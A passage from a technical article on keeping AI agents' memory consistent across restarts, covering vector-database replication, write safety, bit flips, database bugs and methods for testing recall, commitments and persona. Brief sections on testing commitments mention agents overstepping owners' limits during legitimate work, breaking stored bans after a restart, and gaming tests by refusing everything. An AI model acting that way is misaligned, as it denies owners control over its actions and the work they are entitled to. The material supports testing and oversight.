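| Qdrant | One replica acknowledges a write; one replica answers a read | More replicas for writes or reads; ordering of writes through a leader | The default doesn't satisfy R + W > N when a shard has several replicas |
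| Weaviate | A majority for writes and for reads | All replicas | Read settings don't affect which entries a search finds |
| Milvus | A read may miss the last few seconds of writes | Strong: a read waits for the latest data | The Session level covers only the client's own writes |

By default, Qdrant prioritizes availability and search speed over consistency. A developer who wants the two-out-of-three rule can raise W to 2, but also has to choose the right read option. The "quorum" option queries a random majority of the replicas and returns only the entries that all of them hold. If A and B have a new entry and C doesn't, a quorum read of A and C omits it, even though R + W is 4. The "majority" option would include the entry because it queries every replica and returns whatever most of them hold. Qdrant also temporarily takes a replica out of service if it failed to apply a confirmed write,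 so the problem mainly affects writes that are still being copied to the replicas.

Since version 1.19, a Qdrant client can attach a fixed label to its requests so that they all go to the same replica. This stops an entry from appearing and disappearing between identical searches, although the chosen replica may be out of date. Qdrant suggests using a user or session identifier as the label. For an agent that must keep its memory across restarts, a permanent agent identifier is better, because a new session identifier could send its requests to a different replica.

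Weaviate's defaults satisfy the rule, but the rule only partly covers similarity search. The index on the machine that handles the search, together with the indexes of any other shards involved, determines which entries match. The read setting only affects which version of those entries is returned. If the agent edits its existing refund entry, a search that finds the entry can return the new text. But if the agent adds the withdrawal as a separate entry, a search on a replica that missed that write won't find it at any read setting. Weaviate considers this rare because it requires a failed machine or a network problem. Fetching the entry by its identifier avoids this failure.

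Deleting the old permission is riskier than editing it. When an entry exists on one replica and not on another, the second may have missed its creation, or the first may have missed its deletion. Under one of Weaviate's settings, the database may then restore the entry. Since version 1.36, Weaviate's default has been to keep the later change, so a deletion at time 100 overrides a re-creation at 90 but not one at 110. Vespa, a search database, records the deletion in a "tombstone", which it copies between replicas like any other document.

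In Milvus, each search has a guarantee time, and the machine that runs the search waits until it has all data up to that time. At the Strong consistency level, the guarantee time is the present. At the Bounded level, the default, it is slightly earlier. Zilliz's programming reference page *ConsistencyLevel* puts the difference at five seconds. At the Session level, it is the time of the client's own last write. At the Eventually level, the machine searches without waiting.

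Suppose Milvus receives the withdrawal at 12:00:00 and the restarted agent searches at 12:00:03. With the five-second allowance, the guarantee time is 11:59:58, so a machine that has received data only up to 11:59:59 can answer immediately with results that omit the withdrawal. After 12:00:05, every search includes it. An agent that a supervisor restarts within seconds is therefore more likely to miss the withdrawal than one that a person restarts ten minutes later.

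The Session level protects an agent while it keeps running, but a restarted process is a new client, so its earlier writes count as another session's. According to Zilliz's *Understanding Consistency Models for Vector Databases*, this level guarantees only that writes from other sessions will arrive eventually, while the Strong level adds 200 milliseconds or more to each search. Milvus also accepts a guarantee time that the developer supplies. The program could save the time of its last write outside the process and supply it as the guarantee time after the restart, which would cover the agent's own writes without waiting for everybody else's.

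### Reloading in a fixed order

Strict reads are affordable at startup because there are few of them, and all three databases let a program set the level for individual requests. Five searches at Milvus's Strong level would add about a second to a restart if they ran one after another. A sensible order for the new process is:

1. Obtain the sole right to act as this agent, so that no older copy is still writing.
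2. Resend any writes that the agent's own log lists as unconfirmed.
3. Fetch the persona prompt, standing rules and permissions by identifier, at a strict read level.
4. Load the unfinished tasks and compare them with the record of actions already taken in the outside world.
5. Search the rest of the memory at the ordinary level as the work requires.

The agent resends unconfirmed writes before reloading permissions because one of those writes may record the manager's withdrawal of permission. It reloads permissions before tasks because a queued refund may no longer be allowed.

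At each step the program has to distinguish an empty result from a failed query. If an agent finds no rules because the shard is unreachable, it must not conclude that none exist. Weaviate makes the same distinction in an enterprise feature that rebuilds a replica after a disk is lost. The machine looks for another replica to copy from. If any replica is unreachable, the machine retries instead of starting with an empty shard, because the unreachable replica might hold the data. After ten failed attempts, which take about 20 minutes, the shard stays out of service until the next startup or until an operator intervenes.

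### Text that changes before its embedding

A system that keeps text and embeddings in separate databases has to write twice for each change. Suppose the agent changes "Lena handles refund questions" to "Lena handles shipping questions". Between the two writes, the entry has the new text and the old embedding. A search about refunds finds it and returns a sentence about shipping, while a search about shipping may miss it. If the process crashes between the writes, the mismatch stays until somebody repairs it.

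Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured a mean delay of 3.54 milliseconds between updating an entry's metadata and updating its embedding. They used 50,000 documents and simulated separate metadata and embedding stores with PostgreSQL tables, not a real vector database. They also report 3.54 milliseconds as the mean duration of the whole write, so the delay between the two updates was probably a little shorter. In a working system it could be far longer, because the program may have to wait for the embedding model and then send the result to another machine.

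An atomic write closes this gap because both changes take effect together or not at all. When Budigi and Sirigiri put text and embedding in one table and updated them in one transaction, the gap disappeared and the mean write took 2.87 milliseconds. They also estimate that this design needs about 120 lines of synchronising code instead of 1,800. However, everything has to fit in one database, and they concede that specialised systems keep a significant advantage for plain similarity search over 100 million embeddings.

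Orogat's MemState, a prototype memory built on a graph database, stores a new value, refreshes its embedding and checks the change against the memory's own policies in a single transaction. If the check fails, MemState cancels the whole change. However, the prototype runs on an embedded database. To provide the same guarantee across several machines, the machines would have to agree before each commit.

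Developers who keep text and embeddings in separate databases can settle for a weaker guarantee that the two will eventually match, with no fixed deadline. The program saves the new text together with a note that its embedding is due, and a background job retries until it has written the embedding. Many vector databases can also hold the text. Qdrant, for example, stores embeddings and their accompanying data in the same segments, so a program can send both in one request.

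### Writes repeated after a crash

A process can crash after the store has applied a write but before the confirmation arrives. The new process then can't tell whether the write succeeded. In Qdrant, even a write that returns an error may have reached some of the replicas, and the client has to send it again to make them consistent.

If each attempt to write a memory gets a new random identifier, resending the write creates a duplicate. Duplicates do more harm in an agent's memory than in most databases because their embeddings are nearly identical, so they rank next to one another in searches. If a search returns five entries, three copies of one memory take up three of them.

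An idempotent write, which has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, avoids this. In Qdrant, an entry replaces any earlier entry with the same identifier, so a program can safely resend an entry if it keeps the identifier. A hash of the text is a poor identifier because a language model that extracts the same memory again may word it differently. It is safer to write the finished entry and its identifier to the agent's log before the first attempt, and to resend the logged copy unchanged.

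Logging unconfirmed writes adds one write per memory and creates a new risk from late retries. If the log still lists Monday's "refunds up to €100" as unconfirmed, resending it on Tuesday afternoon would overwrite its later withdrawal. A version number prevents this if the store accepts only a version higher than the one it holds. Qdrant Edge, the edition of Qdrant that runs inside an application, lets a program attach a condition to an update, which is one way to build such a check.

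### Two live copies of one agent

A supervisor that loses contact with a machine cannot tell whether the agent there has crashed or only the network has failed. If it starts a replacement and the first machine comes back, two copies of the agent write to the same memory.

Suppose an entry lists two customers waiting for a call, Ana and Ben. One copy of the agent adds Chen, and the other calls Ben and removes him. If the first copy's version survives, Ben is still on the list and gets a second call. If the other version survives, the list contains only Ana, and nobody calls Chen. At Qdrant's default settings, some replicas may keep one version and some the other. Weaviate's *cluster architecture* likewise imposes no order on operations that pass through a coordinator.

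Qdrant's strong ordering sends all writes through one permanent leader, so the replicas apply them in the same order and end up with the same data. The later write still erases the earlier one, though, and writes may stop while the leader is down. Vespa keeps the newest version of the whole document and doesn't merge individual fields, so it would also lose one of the changes.

A lease is an exclusive right to write that expires unless the holder renews it, which prevents a second copy of the agent from writing at the same time. If the lease lasts 30 seconds, the supervisor waits for it to expire before starting a replacement, so a crash can cause up to 30 seconds of downtime. A shorter lease reduces the wait but increases the chance that a brief network fault removes a healthy agent.

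Lease expiry alone doesn't stop an old copy from writing. Suppose the first copy holds lease 7, freezes in the middle of a write, and wakes after the replacement has obtained lease 8. It may send its write before it detects that its lease has ended, so the store has to check the lease number and reject anything below 8. As a related safeguard, Xvec has each writer check, before publishing a change, that CURRENT still names the version it opened. A writer with an outdated version gets an error and cannot overwrite the newer data.

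Versioned merging lets both copies continue. The store keeps the version both copies started from and compares each change with it. If that version listed Ana and Ben, and one copy added Chen while the other removed Ben, the merged list is Ana and Chen. This requires extra storage for old versions and a rule for changes that contradict each other. The rule is easy for a list of calls. For a permission, if one copy records that a manager withdrew it and the other that the manager confirmed it, the program can apply the stricter version and ask the manager which is correct. Storing each change as a separate dated value, as MemState does, at least preserves the evidence for that question.

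### One flipped bit

Hardware can also damage an entry that every program handled correctly. Computers commonly store each number of an embedding in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction f. For ordinary positive numbers the value is

2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

The number 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, since 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. If a fault flips the leading 0 to a 1, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

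Suppose an entry has the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a query has the embedding (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.9. If the entry's first number changes to 1.7 × 10^38, the other three have almost no effect on the similarity, which falls to 0.1, the query's first number. Software that adds up the squares in 32-bit arithmetic computes an infinite length, because the square of 1.7 × 10^38 is too large to represent, and the similarity comes out as 0. In both cases, the entry disappears from the results.

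A store that assumes every embedding has length 1 and ranks by the plain product q · v makes the opposite error. The product is now about 1.7 × 10^37, so the damaged entry ranks first for this query and for every other query with a clearly positive first number. Most bit flips do less damage. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

A flipped bit in the text can matter more than one in the embedding, because the agent still retrieves the entry as usual. The characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit in ASCII and UTF-8, so one flip can turn a refund limit of €100 into €900.

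A checksum catches both kinds of damage. The store computes one when it writes the data and compares it with a new one when it reads the data back. The four bytes of 0.5 are 63, 0, 0 and 0, and after the flip they are 127, 0, 0 and 0, so even a plain sum of the bytes would reveal the change. Databases use stronger codes such as CRC32, a 32-bit checksum that detects every single-bit error. This adds a few bytes to each block and some computation to each read. Entries that nobody reads also need periodic checks, or the damage may go unnoticed until the last good replica is gone.

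A checksum only detects the damage, and the store still needs an intact replica to repair it. A checksum also misses a deliberate change if the attacker recomputes it, so detecting tampering requires signatures. When Weaviate rebuilds a lost replica, it compares CRC32 checksums to decide which files it has already copied correctly. This comparison can't detect damage that was already in the source file, because the copy will match it.

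Weaviate's routine comparison between replicas would probably miss a flipped bit, because it is based on the time of each object's latest update, which the flipped bit leaves unchanged. Vespa's replicas likewise compare checksums of metadata. Weaviate's comparison does find missed updates efficiently. It uses hash trees, in which each leaf summarises a group of entries and each higher node summarises the nodes below it. If the top nodes match, the comparison ends; otherwise it continues only down the branches that differ. The default tree for a collection with a single tenant has 65,536 leaves, or about 15 entries per leaf for a million entries, and takes up about 2 megabytes.

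### Bugs in the databases

Software faults can also damage stored memory. In *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,671 accepted bug fixes from 15 open-source systems, including Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate, and confirmed 1,463 distinct bugs. Functional failures, such as wrong results or missing matches, made up 57.3% of the symptoms. Crashes accounted for 15.1%, failures to install or start for 10.2%, faulty logs and documentation for 10.1%, and slow performance for 7.3%.

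| Part of the database | Bugs | Share | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query processing | 711 | 48.6% | Wrong similarity scores or filters |
| Configuration | 387 | 26.5% | Incompatible libraries, misleading logs |
| Storage | 182 | 12.4% | Unreadable records, wrong sharding |
| Parsing and interaction | 125 | 8.5% | Misread requests, access errors |
| Index | 58 | 4.0% | Index not in step with the data |

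These shares count the bugs developers fixed, not how often users lost data. They are also weighted towards Milvus and Vespa, which supplied nearly half the bugs even though the researchers took only recent fixes from them. The percentages for single products can be based on very few bugs. For example, 40.7% of Qdrant's bugs were in storage, but that is 11 out of 27.

The large share of functional failures is worrying for an agent's memory because these failures can go unnoticed. A supervisor can detect a crash and react to it, but an agent gets no sign that a search has left out a match. Replicas offer little protection, because they normally run the same software and can make the same mistake. When they do, even a strict read setting returns the wrong answer, since all the replicas agree on it.

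Some of the storage bugs affected recovery. Xie and colleagues describe one case in which Milvus failed to restore its data after a crash, and another in which pgvecto.rs, a vector extension for PostgreSQL, could not recover its database after a power cut. Recovery code runs only after something has gone wrong, so a team that never tests crash recovery may not discover bugs like these until it restarts and needs the data.

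## Testing what a restarted agent has kept

Developers need to test the agent as well as the database, because the database can pass every check on its files and replicas while the agent fails to recall a customer or keep a commitment. They can ask the agent the same questions before and after a restart, but a language model's output is partly random, so some answers change even when the memory is intact.

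### Comparing a restart with no restart

A fair test compares the restarted agent with the same agent at the same moment without a restart. Because the model keeps no state of its own between calls, a developer can duplicate a running agent by sending its transcript to the model twice. The test then takes five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's transcript, memory and files.
2. Start two copies that continue from the full transcript.
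3. Start a third copy with an empty context window, and let it load its memory as it would after a real restart.
4. Start a fourth copy with an empty window and an empty store.
5. Give all four the same questions and tasks, and count how often each of the others disagrees with the first copy.

The copies need their own test files and accounts, or the agent could pay one invoice four times. Testing on copies also keeps the test questions out of the real agent's memory, where they could refresh the entries being tested.

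Let C be the number of disagreements between the two continuing copies, R the number for the restarted copy and E the number for the copy with the empty store. The share of the memory's effect that survived the restart is

(E − R) / (E − C)

A result of 1 means that the restart changed no more answers than chance does, and 0 means that it changed as many as having no memory would. In an invented example with 200 questions, C is 20, R is 50 and E is 150, so the share is (150 − 50) / (150 − 20), or 77%. With only 40 questions, the same rates would give 4 disagreements without a restart and 10 with one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

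Disagreements reveal more than scores do, because a restarted agent can get as many answers right as before but on different questions.

The continuing copies also show whether a restart helps. The coding agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran for tens of hours and tended to become less active after a few hours, often falling into idle loops. Resetting them every hour reduced the problem. Five minutes before each reset, the program prompted the agent to update its memory files. A crash gives no warning, so a team should test sudden restarts as well as planned ones.

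### Facts, commitments and behaviour

An agent can remember a rule but break it, or still follow its rules but work differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting separately on each thing that persists, such as tasks, memories of events, skills and permissions. Three kinds of test are useful after a restart. A recall test checks whether the agent can name the supplier its manager banned. A commitment test gives the agent an invoice from that supplier and records whether it pays. A behaviour test examines how the agent works when no stored fact or rule determines what it should do, for example how many sources it checks before answering.

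Users mostly complain about agents' commitments and behaviour. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) lists reports of coding agents that, after compaction, revive rejected approaches, redo finished work, act on plans still awaiting approval or lose their established tone. Questions about stored facts would miss most of these failures. In the one case the paper follows closely, the agent lost a decision in compaction and then behaved differently. A restart can cause the same failure, because the agent also continues from a shortened record.

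Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, show that an agent can recall a stored fact when asked for it without using that fact to describe itself. They wrote 16 profiles for fictional agents, each with a name, a mission, values and a "parent" identity from which the agent descended. Three configurations of GPT-5.6 loaded these profiles from a file at the start of every conversation. When asked directly for its parent, the agent named it in all 48 combinations of profile and configuration, but it did so in 1 of 48 when asked to describe itself and its origins in four sentences.

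The agent had the fact but didn't treat it as part of the answer. In a follow-up with eight profiles, naming the required details in the prompt raised the number of self-descriptions with all three identifiers from none to seven. A developer who saw only the vague self-description might conclude that the reload had failed. Comparing the restarted agent with a continuing copy guards against this mistake, because the copy would probably leave the parent out too.

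Zhao and Zhao propose asking an agent the same questions before and after it moves to another model or machine, but they have not run that test. They did find that Claude Opus 5 scored the same responses an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. A team that changes its judge between the two tests could therefore mistake the difference for memory loss.

A restarted agent can also make the same final choices even though it has changed. In *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (Lan, 2026), agents with different personality settings often chose the same action, although the settings affected how they scored the options. The most informative tasks are therefore those on which the continuing copy and the copy with an empty store usually choose differently.

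A restart test can also include questions at different points in a session, because an agent that loads its persona only at the start may answer the first question in character and a later one out of character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* varied the number of automatic check-in messages that an agent received before a human question, from 1 to 15.

### Current scores for recalling facts

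LongMemEval, a widely used recall benchmark, has 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 tokens, including questions about dates, facts that changed and things the user never mentioned. The benchmark doesn't restart the agent, but a model tested with a memory system has to answer from what that system supplies, much as a restarted agent would.

The best score in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) is 95.6%, from its memory system with GPT-5.5. The system's lowest score across eight models was 92.2%. The paper also lists 94.9% for Mastra and 85.2% for Supermemory, two other memory products.

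Such figures are hard to compare because developers use different models and judges. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems with the same three models, embedding model and judge.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| The whole history | 58.6% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| Results from eleven memory systems (lowest to highest) | 31.8–71.0% | 58.8–79.4% | 63.0–84.0% |
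| Results from two rounds of search in the original text | 72.2% | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Only the passages with the evidence | 73.4% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

The plain search in the fourth row beat every memory system on all three models. It splits the original conversations into pieces and retrieves the relevant ones, so it is the closest match to a simple vector store. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 75 points higher with exactly the right passages than with no history, and about 72 points higher with the search. A store that returns only part of a history can therefore support very good recall, if it keeps the original text and the questions resemble those in the benchmark.

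He and colleagues trace the memory systems' losses partly to information that disappears when a system rewrites a conversation, which is one way consolidation can damage memory. Another part comes from evidence that survives but becomes harder to find. A system may split the evidence over several entries, mix it with unrelated facts or reword it so that it no longer resembles the question. The systems also answered some questions that plain search missed. On MINT-Eval, a benchmark with more complex questions, two of the eleven systems beat plain search when GPT-5.6 Luna was the model.

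Scores with other models can be far lower. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Mem0 scored 56.6% on LongMemEval with Qwen-3.5-9B and 59.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% when it had the whole history. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how another agent will do, and a team should measure recall with its own model, including runs with no history and with the whole history.

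LongMemEval is also easier than retrieval from many real stores. In a study by He and colleagues, simple matching of rare keywords scored above 50% on some popular memory benchmarks, which leaves little room for a better memory system to stand out on them. A shared store with millions of entries contains many more near matches than one user's chat history.

### Testing commitments by what the agent does

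A test should score prohibitions separately from descriptions of what to build, because an average over both can hide the loss of prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them, but it dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This helps explain why *Lost in Context Compaction*, which looked at side constraints, found much heavier losses.

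A rule that survives in the summary or the store may still have no effect, as the BRIDGE experiments showed, so the test should check the agent's actions. The benchmark in *Governance Decay* pairs a rule with a later request that would break it, then uses a program rather than another model to check the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) judges success by the final state of a simulated world. Its harder tasks require the agent to act on the latest value of a fact that has changed, which would expose an agent that still relies on a cancelled permission.

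*The Missing Boundary* adds that the task should be ordinary. Many safety tests give the agent malicious instructions and check whether it refuses. An agent can pass those tests and still overstep its owner's limits during legitimate work, once it has the technical means.

To test whether the agent has kept the ban on Halden Freight, each copy would receive invoices from Halden and from permitted suppliers, without any mention of the ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the continuing copies pay none of the 20 Halden invoices, the restarted copy pays 6 and the copy with an empty store pays all 20. The restart would then have weakened the commitment without erasing it. If the copy with an empty store also refused to pay, the invoices themselves would be suspicious and the test would not measure memory. The invoices from permitted suppliers are included to detect an agent that passes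 by refusing everything.

When the rule is in a vector store, the test should use invoices with varied wording, because a search may return the rule for one invoice and miss it for the next. The test should also cover long gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds much stronger evidence that agents can finish a limited task than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

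### Swapping memories between agents

A restart test shows how much behaviour changes, but it cannot easily separate the effects of stored memory and the persona prompt, because both normally reload together. Swapping one of them between two agents can separate these effects. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, using agents from a simulated society. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself, and the agents talked on three simulated social platforms. The experiment used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B throughout.

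In one simulation, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to the fifty ordinary ones. They saved the agents' states at intervals, swapped memories or personas between saved copies, and gave the copies 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The table shows averages for twenty pairs, each with the authoritarian agent and one ordinary agent. On its scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the most distant state the authoritarian agent reached.

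| Persona prompt | Memory | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.898 |

The authoritarian agent's memory moved an ordinary agent from 0.187 to 0.604, about 60% of the way to the donor's 0.898. The donor's persona prompt moved an ordinary agent slightly less. The difference was statistically significant, and memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs.

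In a plot of the two main dimensions, the recipients fall between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, which suggests that they came to resemble the donor. Distance from a centre alone would not prove this, since they could have moved equally far in another direction.

All twenty pairs had the same donor, simulated world and model. The donor was extreme, and a milder agent's memories might have less influence. Memory and persona are also not fully separate here, because the authoritarian agent chose what to remember and how to word it.

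Alisch and colleagues also restarted the live simulation after swapping two agents' states. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's state took no action on the platforms for 24 hours, like the authoritarian agent itself, which had already fallen silent. The authoritarian agent took 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's state, compared with 49 by the ordinary agent when it kept that state. In another swap, between two active agents, one sent 1,148 messages to others, compared with 53 when it kept its own state.

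These live restarts moved the agents' conversation history along with their memory, so they show the effect of restoring a complete state. An agent that loses its context window and has only its store recovers less. The tests on saved copies exchanged only memory, which makes them closer to an ordinary restart.

Those tests show that stored text can change an agent's character as well as its knowledge. But even they did not depend on similarity search, because the program automatically inserted a snapshot of the memory into the agent's context. An agent that searches its memory and retrieves five entries about a late delivery might learn little about how it usually treats people, so the effect could be much smaller than 60% and vary between tasks.

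### Changing the model behind the memory

Operators sometimes restart an agent on a different model because it is cheaper or more capable. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the new model continues from the old one's history. In each series of linked tasks, an agent bought six compatible products on one budget, planned a trip for a growing group, or answered a complicated question through successive web searches. In separate runs, the researchers changed the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. They compared the new model's results on the remaining tasks with its results when it had done every session itself.

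The next table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed, with the three kinds of task weighted equally. A raw history includes the old model's reasoning, actions and results. In a summarised history, a model condensed the old model's work in each session but kept the user's requests word for word.

| Change of model | No change | Raw history | Summarised history |
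|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8% | 38.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.2% | 16.9% |

The small Qwen3.5-4B more than doubled its score when it inherited a stronger model's raw history, but most of that gain disappeared when it received summaries instead. The stronger models scored lower with the small model's history than with their own, and using summaries made the drop smaller.

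Across all swaps and tasks, the gap between the two models' own scores correlated strongly with the change in the new model's score (r = 0.93). This could be partly because a stronger model leaves behind more correct results. To check, Choi and colleagues kept only cases in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier sessions. The changes were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91. These correlations probably overstate the underlying effect somewhat, because both quantities subtract the new model's own score. The direct comparisons in the table do not have this problem.

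The new model also picked up the old one's habits. Choi and colleagues measure this for each habit with the ratio

π = (v(X→Y) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y))

where v(X) is the old model's average on some measure of behaviour, v(Y) is the new model's average with its own history, and v(X→Y) is the new model's average with the old model's history. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the new model behaves as the old one did.

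In an invented example, the old model checks the supplier's bank account on 80% of invoices and the new model on 20%. With the old model's history, the new model checks 65%. The ratio is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75, so the new model has moved three-quarters of the way to the old model's rate. If it checked only 14%, the ratio would be −0.1. If the new model normally checked 20% and the old one 22%, an accidental rise of three points would give a ratio of 1.5. Choi and colleagues therefore leave out measures on which the two models hardly differ.

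In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B normally used about 4 words per search and Qwen3.5-27B about 8. When given the larger model's raw history, the smaller one moved almost all the way to the larger model's search length (π = 0.94). π fell to 0.44 when the researchers removed the larger model's reasoning from the history, and to −0.17 when they summarised the sessions. The smaller model evidently needed to see examples of longer searches to pick up the habit.

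The agents in this study had their history in the context window, up to about 120,000 tokens, rather than retrieving it from a store. A vector store of short extracted facts resembles the summaries more than the raw history, so it may preserve what happened but not how the agent worked. A store that returns pieces of old transcripts might pass on some habits, depending on which pieces match the query. Nobody has measured either case with this method.

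How best to pass on history depends on which model wrote it. For agents that change models repeatedly, Choi and colleagues summarised the weaker model's sessions and left the stronger model's unchanged, which gave better results than raw history in every setting they tried. Applying the same rule to a vector store would require labelling each entry with the model that wrote it.

The model also affects how well an agent can use an unchanged store. When He and colleagues kept the stored memory fixed and changed the model that answered from it, the scores of many memory systems varied more than those of plain search. A restart test is therefore worth repeating after a model upgrade, even if the database hasn't changed.

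### Measuring an agent's persona

Measures such as words per search catch only the habits that a researcher thought to count. *Measuring What Persists* takes a broader approach with Ada, the agent whose program loads an identity card into every session. Its author, Andrew Tanner, put seven questions to the agent 50 times each, with and without the card, and recorded how the responses began. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the distance between them is

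d(P, Q) = √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Menon uses to define continuity. The distance is 0 when the probabilities match, and reaches its maximum of about 0.83 when the two sets have no opening in common.

The card's effect was smallest (0.28) when Ada was challenged to prove that it has a persistent identity, and largest (0.83) when it was asked for a status update. In 200 responses to the status request, Ada used 55 different openings with the card and only one without it. This comparison could show whether a restarted agent has lost its persona prompt, even if each answer looks reasonable on its own.

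The same method could compare a restarted copy with a continuing one, but small samples exaggerate the distance between them. An agent with dozens of possible openings will produce a somewhat different set of 50 each time it is sampled, so it will appear to differ from itself. Comparing two continuing copies, with the same number of samples from each, shows how much of the distance comes from this effect.

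Tanner also looked for drift by filling Ada's context with neutral text before asking the questions. At about 155,000 tokens, the first word of the agent's answers to two questions changed from Ada's usual word to the one the model typically used without the card. At about 280,000 tokens, the entropy of the openings of its replies to the status request had fallen by 54%, meaning they were less varied. The distances between Ada's responses to different questions also shrank, and the agent seemed to be losing its character as the context grew.

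However, the filler was a single passage repeated many times. When Tanner used varied text instead, the distances did not change up to 150,000 tokens. Tanner now attributes the shrinking distances to the repetition, not the context's length. The changes in first words and entropy came from runs with the same repetitive filler, and nobody has rerun them with varied text. Any text added to a restart test to simulate a long working life should therefore resemble real work.

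Another weakness was that the distances between questions were at their maximum both with and without the card, so they could not distinguish Ada from the bare model. Before relying on a measure, a team should check that it distinguishes the continuing copy from the copy with an empty store.

In a smaller test, ten turns of conversation that encouraged flattery changed Ada's responses, and reloading the card did not change them back. A team should therefore restart some copies from conversations that have gone badly, especially if the program reloads recent conversation along with the memory.

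The measured runs loaded the full 4,200-token card and no session memories. Their results are relevant to a persona prompt that a vector store returns in full by its identifier, but they cannot show what happens when a similarity search returns a few entries out of thousands.

### Finding the step that lost a memory

Another copy of the agent can help locate the fault in a vector store. This copy restarts with every stored entry in its context window, so it doesn't depend on search. If the store is too large for that, the developer can use identifiers to fetch the entries relevant to each question.

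In the invented example with 200 questions, the continuing copies disagreed on 20 and the restarted copy on 50. Suppose the copy given every entry disagrees on 30. Then about 10 of the restarted copy's 30 extra disagreements come from information that the agent never stored or stored in a poor form, and about 20 come from entries that the search did not return. These are estimates, because a very full context can also make a model overlook something.

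He and colleagues used a similar method on their memory systems, giving the model only the entries that contained the evidence for each question. Two systems, MAGMA and LightMem, then scored almost as well as a model given the relevant original text. They did far worse in normal use because they failed to deliver the evidence to the model, even though they had kept most of it.

If search is at fault, the developer can vary the number of returned entries, for example 5, 20 and 50. If performance improves steadily as the number rises, the right entries are in the store but rank too low. Repeating the searches with an exact comparison of all embeddings shows whether the index is missing close matches. For a store on several machines, the test should also include a restart within seconds of an important write and another with one replica offline. None of the experiments above varied shards or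 replicas, so they cannot show how often these faults would affect an agent.

### Changes that a behaviour test cannot detect

A restarted agent can pass all these tests even if someone has tampered with its memory. The change may affect something no question covers, or it may have been made before the snapshot, so the continuing copies have it too.

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a more general limit. If two requests would leave an agent in exactly the same state, but only one comes from somebody with the authority to make the change, a test that looks only at the resulting state cannot distinguish them, however many questions it asks. An authorised correction can also change an agent's answers a great deal.

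A check based on similar wording accepted 60% of the invalid changes in a set of artificial examples. The test by He and Yu instead checks each change against records of who requested it, what evidence supported it and which rules applied at the time. It returns "indeterminate" if required evidence is missing. Even complete records cannot show that a stored claim is true, because an authorised user can save something false.

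## Keeping old memories findable when the index or embedding model changes

A memory can be correct and intact on every replica but still never reach the agent. It drops out of the search results if no link in the index leads to it any more, or if the query is embedded with a different model from the one used for the memory. A checksum doesn't detect either fault because the entry itself hasn't changed.

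### How an entry loses its last incoming link

In HNSW, the layered graph that many vector stores search, each entry lists the entries it links to but not those that link to it. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that storing incoming links as well would double the size of the link lists, and every change would have to update two lists. When an entry is deleted, the index has no record of which entries linked to it. Editing a memory causes the same problem, because most graph indexes replace an embedding by deleting the old version and inserting a new one.

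Suppose an agent that pays invoices has four memories about transport. One of them notes that Halden Freight charged for missing deliveries, which is why the manager banned the company. The agent now deletes an old price quote and saves a new one. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe how hnswlib, an open-source version of HNSW, handles such a replacement:

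1. It marks the old quote as deleted, so that searches no longer return it.
2. When the new quote arrives, it chooses the old quote's slot for it.
3. It collects the entries that the old quote linked to, here the pallet prices and the note on missing deliveries.
4. Each of these entries chooses its outgoing links again. The candidates are the old quote's neighbours, their neighbours and the new quote.
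5. The new quote takes over the slot and gets its own links.

| Entry | Links to, before | Links to, after |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet prices | Transport budget, old quote | Transport budget, new quote |
| Transport budget | Pallet prices, old quote | Pallet prices, new quote |
| Old quote | Pallet prices, missing deliveries | (gone) |
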